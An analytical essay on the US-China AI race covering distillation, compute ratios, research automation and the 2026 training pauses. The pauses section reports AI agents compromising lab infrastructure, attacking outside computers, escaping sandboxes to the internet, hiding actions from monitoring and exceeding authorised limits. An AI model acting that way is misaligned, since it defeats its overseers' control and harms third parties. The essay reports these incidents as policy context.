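Frontier labs have no stronger model to learn from. They increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American firms now spend more than half of their compute on this and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese lab that trains on an American model's answers can skip much of this trial and error. It can also choose its questions to build particular skills (Center for a New American Security [CNAS],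 2026).

Chinese laboratories seem to be most interested in coding. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, and it concentrated on getting Claude to write and test software on its own. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, according to Toner (2026), who testified to the Senate in April. ChinaTalk reports that in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

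Chinese distillation of American models extends beyond a few laboratories. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found companies writing software to automate distillation and hiring specialists to prepare the data. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and developers everywhere use it on their own models or with permission. The American laboratories object because their terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers.

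The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months for China, which is equivalent to cutting the American compute advantage from 16-fold to fourfold. The Institute calibrated its estimate partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, an openly available reasoning model.

In those experiments, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of R1's work to train smaller models. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares these smaller models with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to produce each word. A model with 32 billion parameters almost matched R1 on a set of mathematics problems, scoring 94.3% against 97.3%, but fell further behind on graduate-level science questions, with 62.1% against 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics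 but only 33.8% in science.

How much compute distillation saves therefore depends heavily on the test. Ho finds savings of several-fold on the science questions and well over a hundredfold in mathematics. Developers can choose tests that make a distilled model look good, so he gives more weight to evidence covering many skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used. Ho concludes that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold, which is consistent with the Institute's fourfold figure, though he calls the evidence patchy.

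DeepSeek's experiment differs from copying Claude in two ways. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could read all of its reasoning, which Anthropic's customers usually can't, so the experiment makes distillation from American models look too easy. But it also makes distillation look too hard, because DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to only about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Nobody has published a good estimate of which effect is larger.

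Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. This isn't clearly independent support, because Khan co-wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an Institute for Progress report that recommends that the government help companies counter distillation.

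In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. At 13-fold growth, that would give a lead of about six months, close to the one Epoch measures, and leave much less for distillation to explain. But to have even 1/3.5 of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, a Chinese laboratory would have needed nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of all the AI chips in China. Alibaba or ByteDance might have come close, especially with chips rented abroad. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the best Chinese models, probably didn't.

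### The other ways to follow

Chinese laboratories also save money by waiting until training data gets cheaper. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, two identical laboratories buy the same data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, but one buys them a few months later for a tenth of the price. That laboratory gets the same results and can spend the savings on something else.

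Ideas spread even when nobody publishes the details. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it gave only a general description of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, scoring about 80 on a measure where the original scored 90, according to Epoch AI. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. The conversion rule already assumes that both countries know the same methods, so shared ideas help to explain why the lead isn't longer than 13 months, but not why it is shorter.

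A company that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would still have to train its own. If a new training run takes three months, the company would be at least three months behind. Ho adds that Chinese and American laboratories learn from each other. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American laboratories read its papers.

Theft could have the largest effect, because a spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets in training, would have the finished model. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States through theft, distillation or cheaper data.

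### Can American laboratories stop the copying?

Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to make distillation harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and its new measures together may reduce its revenue by 5–7%, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting 90–99% less data. OpenAI had testers try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%, ChinaTalk reports.

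These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through computers in other countries, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Student models trained on the reconstructions improved a lot.

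Hiding a model's reasoning does the least to stop other laboratories from copying its coding ability, because customers can still see each action the model takes. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, a laboratory can collect those actions, run the code to check that it works, and train its own model on the successful examples. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating research, so the defences may be weakest where a lead would be most valuable.

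Cutting off distillation would hurt some Chinese companies more than others. Interconnected argues that start-ups distil because they lack data, while large companies have plenty of their own and would be barely affected if they had to stop. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, which weakens the argument, although a company can distil without depending on it.

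Some Chinese executives think their laboratories should stop distilling. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. By one account, he wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he also said that copying Claude would let ByteDance close the gap but make it hard to pull ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar point in 2024, when he said that China would always be a follower if it didn't become more original. If they are right, distillation shortens the American lead but can't reverse it, and effective defences against distillation might eventually push Chinese laboratories towards research that could.

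Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if the defences hold. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in the export controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the conversion rule, a 12-month lead needs a 13-fold advantage in compute, which American laboratories may already have. A 24-month lead would need about 170-fold, unless the frontier slowed down or research automation changed the relationship. Even if Chinese laboratories had to rely on domestic chips, and the compute ratio rose to 50 to 1 to match the ratio of the two countries' output, the lead would be only 18 months by this rule.

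### Do Chinese laboratories use compute better?

Chinese laboratories might instead be close behind because they get more out of each chip. Epoch AI's data seem to support this. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, almost 16 times as many. GPT-5 scored only five points higher, and the top American score had risen by those five points in less than four months.

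But both explanations predict this result. A laboratory needs less compute if its engineers are better or if a stronger model has supplied its training data. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5, so Moonshot also had more time to learn from other laboratories' discoveries. In any case, the final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI finds that most of it goes to experiments.

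Much of the excitement about Chinese efficiency came from DeepSeek, which appeared to have trained a leading model for $6 million. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a later analysis that put the cost nearer $1.6 billion. The $6 million probably covers one training run, and the $1.6 billion probably covers the company's hardware, which it can use for many runs, so neither figure fairly measures what the model cost.

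Chinese laboratories have made advances in efficiency. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text. Ho grants that a shortage of chips may encourage such work, and that a company with a huge training run risks more by trying an experimental method. But he thinks laboratories with more compute are more likely to innovate quickly, because they can test more ideas and pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as well as reasoning models. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, which favors laboratories with more chips.

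Explaining the missing six months without distillation would require Chinese laboratories to be about four times as efficient as American ones and to stay that way while publishing many of their methods. That seems unlikely, but a smaller advantage is quite possible, and the available data can't separate it from the effects of copying.

Neither country has a clear lead in AI talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China, and more of them now stay to work there, according to 80,000 Hours. But early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions remain in the United States. China produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, but the United States recruits from the whole world,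 so the AI Futures Project isn't sure which country has the larger talent pool.

### When AI does the research

So far, compute has given American laboratories a roughly constant lead. Automating research could widen that lead, because a laboratory with more chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments.

Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute would make a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast as that of a rival with equally capable models. This fits a simple formula, in which R is the compute ratio:

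relative research speed = R^0.5

With an exponent of 1, doubling compute would double a laboratory's speed. With an exponent of 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Extra compute brings diminishing returns because research is hard to divide up. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, large training runs take months, and a thousand AI researchers will often have the same idea. Nobody knows the exponent precisely. If it were 0.3, Parrack's laboratory would be only about 1.5 times as fast, and if it were 0.7, about 2.4 times.

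These speeds would quickly widen the American lead. Suppose the United States is six steps ahead, where a step is the progress China makes in a month. If it moves at 1.9 steps a month, it will be almost 17 steps ahead after a year. The lead has not grown like this since 2023, even though American laboratories have had far more compute throughout, partly because AI systems did little of the research. Ho described their contribution in April 2026 as noticeable but not yet game-changing. Copying also means that China speeds up when America does, and this could continue as long as Chinese laboratories can use or study the latest American models. Parrack's estimate is therefore most relevant to a future in which AI does much of the research and American laboratories keep the results to themselves.

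*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even after pooling its chips and stealing algorithms and finished models. China's national project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. The group argues that compute decides the outcome because algorithms leak too easily to give either country a lasting advantage, and China can't make enough chips by 2028.

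Under the conversion rule, however, a lead of 1.5 to 2 times in compute is worth only two to three months. Today's relationship between compute and progress therefore can't fully explain why China stays as much as six months behind in the scenario. Research automation could explain the rest, since the leading company would have more and better automated researchers. The group also made deliberately cautious assumptions about compute, expecting China to start pooling its chips in 2026 while the United States left its own divided among companies. If China pools less than that, the American lead will be larger.

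*Why America Wins* uses the same model of research to argue that talent can't make up for a lack of compute. In one calculation, AI systems multiply the number of researchers by 1,000, and each works as well as today's best human researchers. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments. The paper concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would "barely" matter.

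This seems too strong. If research speed rose as a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times as many researchers would imply an exponent of about 0.47. Four times the talent would then make research 1.9 times as fast, the same speedup Parrack expects from a 3.5-fold compute advantage. The true effect should be smaller, because the AI researchers in the calculation are also much better than the average human researcher. But it could still matter in a race where the two sides are only months apart.

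The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. The AI Futures Project adds researchers while the number of chips stays the same, so experiments become the bottleneck. Parrack adds chips, which provide both researchers and experiments, so extra compute should help more than extra researchers alone. But the exponents are almost equal. Either Parrack's estimate for compute is on the low side or the AI Futures Project's estimate for researchers is on the high side, and neither has yet been able to check the numbers against a laboratory that has automated its research.

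### If China steals the weights

Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. He cites RAND's finding that frontier laboratories aren't on course to protect themselves against a determined government.

If China stole the latest American model and drew level, the difference in compute would remain. In the earlier example, the United States gains 0.9 steps on China every month, so it would need almost seven months to get six steps ahead again. If China stole a new model every six months, the lead would never reach six steps. A faster research programme therefore helps a country much less if it can't keep its models secure.

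The AI Futures Project points out that many researchers would resign if the government tightened security by moving them to a guarded military base and taking away their phones. It doesn't expect either country to stop the leaks entirely by 2028.

China would also need chips to use a stolen model. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies to do economic work or defend against cyberattacks. In 2025, RAND expected Chinese models to catch up but thought America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage in putting AI to work. Having more copies helps most with work that can be divided among them, such as searching millions of lines of software for flaws. It helps less if a few copies of a stolen model are enough to do serious damage.

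## What has slowed AI development inside each country?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model until January. These are the clearest slowdowns in the United States so far. A slowdown can be deliberate, such as a law or a planned delay, or unplanned, such as an accident or a shortage of money. The summer pauses were partly both, because the companies chose to stop, but only after their AI agents had attacked or interfered with other people's computers.

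### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first stoppage began on 20 July. After discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that runs code for models in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI hasn't said when it had meant to start that run, but if the date was 20 July, the delay was 39 days.

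OpenAI was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and it slowed Astra's development. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this may have been the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI confirmed the danger in *Path to Astra* (2026), but judged its new safeguards good enough for a release, which began in early September.

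Later that month a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

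Another accident could easily cause a third pause. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that test AI safety, found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

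OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had already trained the model, though, and could still learn from it. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, the pauses and the cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by "weeks to months".

Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

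The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is a clearer case of pacing, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. For its next model, the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. More than 100 extra employees are moving to that work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. A critic quoted in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the original plans.

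American AI is not necessarily improving more slowly than before. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research. Progress accelerated despite the summer pause, which fell within that year. But Anthropic might have moved even faster without the pause, and when progress is twice as fast, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

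Some safety measures continue to use compute after a pause ends. OpenAI now uses AI systems to watch for dangerous behaviour by its models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors. Even if the same overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, the delay would be less than one month under the rule that converts compute into months, assuming 13-fold annual growth.

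### The law Amodei has proposed

Companies can abandon voluntary pauses at will. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but Axios reports that it dropped the promise in February 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than companies slowing down when they saw fit. Amodei now wants Congress to make safeguards compulsory, and his November essay outlines a five-part law.

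The first would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. The second would require government agencies or licensed testers to test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training as well as its release. The third would place independent evaluators inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

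The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security research. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction.

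A waiting period matters more as the time between generations gets shorter. Suppose a laboratory takes c months to build each generation of models and then has to wait w months before the new one can help with research. If research stood still during the wait, the laboratory's speed would fall to this fraction of what it had been:

relative speed = c / (c + w)

If a laboratory took six months to build each generation of models, a three-month wait per generation would reduce its speed to two-thirds of what it would be without the wait. If automated research cut the building time to one month, the same wait would reduce its speed to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

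The fifth part would set capability thresholds and the safety measures a model must have to pass each one. An agency, perhaps the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would block models that were too capable for their safeguards. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute. This part goes further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in June. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

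Anthropic has started with a much shorter, voluntary wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, too few to make a large difference. The legal version of the rule could make one, because six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

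Others doubt the rules would work as written. The blogger thezvi supports independent audits but worries that companies could satisfy a risk-assessment law without taking its purpose seriously. He also says the labs that already host evaluators haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. HotAir objects that the law would bind only American companies and that many of the available auditors have ties to Anthropic.

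### What can get through Congress?

The November midterm elections made some kind of AI law more likely. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

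But President Trump opposes most restrictions and prefers companies to police themselves. In September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any stronger bill would have to survive his veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Even if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

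The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties, but a stronger version may lose it. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, wants to add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. Lawmakers disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, and Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

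Other bills would slow development much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to oversee it. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government has safeguards in place. Responding to Amodei, Casar said the country must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

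Reporting and auditing rules therefore have a fair chance of passing, but a compulsory waiting period probably has little chance before Trump's term ends in January 2029, though a serious accident could change that. Nat Purser, who lobbies for compulsory audits, told AP that she is more optimistic than a year ago because the public is paying attention and states have started passing their own laws.

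California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most important state laws for frontier laboratories. Both mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither makes a company wait between models or limits how much compute it can use, so they add paperwork but do little to slow training. States could become stricter, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

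### Data centres and power

Opposition to data centres may slow American AI more than existing safety laws do. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Many people blame them for higher electricity bills, and politicians from both parties have proposed making the owners pay more of the cost.

New power stations are also slow to build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its request for a grid connection. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting, though it would also protect households from some of the costs of data centres. The bill still has to go through amendments and a final vote.

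These obstacles affect AI with a delay, because existing chips keep running after a restriction passes. A company that can't build in one county can also often build in another, and local opposition hasn't removed the American advantage in compute. A nationwide stop could have a larger effect. If it made American laboratories miss a whole year of the world's 2.5-fold growth in compute, the conversion rule implies a setback of about four months, assuming effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

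### China's refusal of American chips

Of China's deliberate choices in 2026, discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip probably slowed its AI development the most. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips so that the industry depends less on the United States. By 11 May, the American Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

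If all the licensed chips had been as powerful as an H200, they would have added almost 45% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. By the conversion rule, that increase equals a little under two months at 13-fold growth and a little under three at fivefold growth. These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates, because some of the AMD chips may have been much weaker and because American licensing and politics also held up the sales.

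Beijing may accept the loss of compute because orders for Huawei's chips help pay for better ones. But memory supply currently limits Huawei's production, so extra orders can't raise it much right away. China is therefore giving up compute now for a chip industry that may be more independent in the 2030s.

### Rules and money in China

China regulated chatbots earlier than the United States. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials check, among other things, that a model doesn't produce politically forbidden content. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August.

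The wait for approval delayed Baidu's product more than its technology, because Baidu kept working on its models and let invited users test them. The rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train its next model before it asks for approval. The final rules were also less strict than the draft of April 2023, which would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version only required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Engineers still spend some of their time on censorship, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

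A lack of money probably holds back the smaller Chinese laboratories more. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised little more than $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November listing, according to ABC News. Chinese open-weight models can cost up to 30 times less to use than American ones, according to a report quoted by HotAir. Low prices attract users but bring in little money for the next training run.

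The large companies are much richer than the start-ups. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. But Anthropic raised more than that in a single share sale. More money would help a start-up more than it would help Alibaba or Tencent, which are short of chips rather than cash.

### The technology crackdown of 2020–2022

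China's government has slowed its own technology companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation the previous month. Over the next two years regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects. They also approved no new video games for almost nine months.

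The companies lost a great deal of value. Alibaba's American shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the cancelled listing. Tencent's annual revenue fell in 2022 for the first time since it went public. The crackdown can't account for all of these losses, because China also had harsh Covid lockdowns and technology shares fell around the world in 2022.

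The effect on AI is much less clear. Regulators were mainly concerned with monopolies, financial risk and control over data, not AI research. The crackdown made investors more cautious about Chinese technology, which probably hurt start-ups, but people still founded AI companies, including MiniMax in late 2021. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips that year.

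The crackdown does show that Beijing will accept large economic losses when it thinks companies threaten its control. If officials saw frontier AI as a similar threat, they could block a company's release or cut off its funding within days. They have reason to hesitate, since the last crackdown hurt growth and American chip controls have made domestic technology more valuable to them.

### Have the delays been long enough?

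The table compares the main slowdowns. Most of the figures for time lost are upper limits, because they include the whole time the work was on hold, even if something useful happened during it.

| Slowdown | Chosen or not | What it held back | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Chosen after an accident | Training | Up to 39 days for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Chosen after an accident | Training and internal use | 11 days |
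| GPT-6.1 Astra | Chosen | Release | Little progress, if any |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Chosen after accidents | Some training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Chosen | Pretraining | At least six weeks |
| Chinese chatbot rules, 2023 | Chosen | Release | Five months for Ernie Bot, but little progress |
| China's refusal of H200s | Chosen | Compute | Less than three months |
| Small capital of Chinese start-ups | Not chosen | Compute and staff | Unknown |

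OpenAI's two pauses lasted at most 50 days in total. If all American laboratories had stopped for that long while China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would have shrunk to a little over five months. The United States lost less time than that, because one American company can keep advancing while another stops. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than six weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended.

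The shelved release makes China look closer to OpenAI than it may be. HotAir quotes a report that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Astra was two months old by then, and the public couldn't use its successor. Kimi was still 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index.

So no domestic slowdown has yet been large enough to put China ahead. China's own slowdowns have kept it further behind, which has probably made the American pauses less of a risk to the US lead. By not buying H200s, China gave up compute that could have gained it about as much time as OpenAI lost.

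Several possible American slowdowns would be long enough to eliminate the country's present lead. Six waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would exceed it if the delays fully added up and China didn't slow down too. The Sanders–Casar bill could have the same effect sooner, depending on how quickly the government set up the agency it calls for. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open. A financial crash that stopped American companies from adding chips for about two years might also be enough, but only if China's supply kept growing at the world's rate, which its chip industry can't yet support.

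## Could the United States slow down without being overtaken?

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asks American companies to slow down, but only to a point. Kumari reports that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, which Amodei considers a significant national security risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also says that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

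Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. But he also hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which seems to be more time than the American lead allows.

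Part of Amodei's answer is to hold China back at the same time, with tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, a crackdown on smuggling and remote access, and better security at the laboratories. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more than the United States. That could happen because of the measures Amodei lists, or because China relies on American progress.

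### What would happen to China's speed?

The usual argument is that the United States has a lead of a fixed number of months, which it can use up by slowing down while China's pace stays the same. For example, suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries normally advance one step a month. If the United States drops to half speed and China keeps its full speed, the nine-step gap shrinks by half a step a month, and China catches up after 18 months.

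Now suppose half of China's speed comes from drafting, and that this half changes in proportion to American speed. If the United States drops to half speed, drafting gives China a quarter of a step a month instead of half a step. China's total speed falls to three-quarters of a step a month, so the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a step a month and China needs 36 months to catch up.

In general, if G is the gap in steps, s is American speed as a fraction of normal, and d is the share of China's speed that comes from drafting, then

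months until China draws level = G / ((1 − d) × (1 − s))

The United States gives up 1 − s steps each month, so by the time China draws level, the United States has given up G / (1 − d) steps in total. This total doesn't depend on s, so a milder slowdown can last longer but gives up the same amount of progress. With a nine-month lead, the total is nine months of progress if China drafts nothing and 18 months if drafting accounts for half its speed. With a lead of six to 12 months and a drafting share of one half, the total would be 12 to 24 months, which is the year or two that Amodei wants.

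Nobody has measured the drafting share. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. These figures describe China's position rather than its speed, but they allow another rough calculation. China can't overtake the United States by following it, so the relevant gap is the one China would face on its own, about 13.5 months. If the United States slowed to half speed, China would take about 27 months to close that gap.

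| Assumption about China | Months until it draws level | US progress given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its full speed | 18 | 9 months |
| It must cover a 13.5-month gap on its own | 27 | 13.5 months |
| Half its speed depends on drafting | 36 | 18 months |

The middle row is probably generous to China, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories could keep up their normal pace without new American ideas.

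Drafting alone can bring a country level with the leader but not past it, because a Chinese laboratory can distil only existing models and copy only methods that someone has already found. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so catching up may take longer than the estimated 36 months. If the help from drafting shrank in proportion to the gap, China would still be more than three steps behind after 36 months. Without drafting, China's speed in the example is half a step a month, the same as the slowed American speed, so it wouldn't pull ahead even after drawing level.

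The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks for a similar reason that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the fear is that China would go on to push the frontier a long way. But cyclists who draft behind a rival often win by sprinting past at the end with the energy they have saved. Chinese laboratories save money and computing time by copying, and could likewise spend both on original research once they had nothing left to copy. They would still have fewer chips than the Americans, who could copy them in turn.

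### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk's analysis, published in December 2026, covers how two kinds of American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. In one scenario, the government limits laboratories' compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

The main reason is that each step up in capability multiplies the compute required. A laboratory that gives up half its compute therefore loses only one doubling. The table applies the rule for converting compute into months, assuming that effective compute grows either 13-fold or fivefold a year. The results are rough arithmetic, not ChinaTalk's estimates.

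| Share of compute given up | Cost at 13-fold growth | Cost at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 months | 2 months |
| Half | 3 months | 5 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | 10 months |
| Nine-tenths | 11 months | 17 months |

To lose a nine-month lead this way, American laboratories would have to give up about 85% of their compute at the faster growth rate, or 70% at the slower one. Chinese laboratories would also have weaker American models to learn from, which would offset some of the lost lead.

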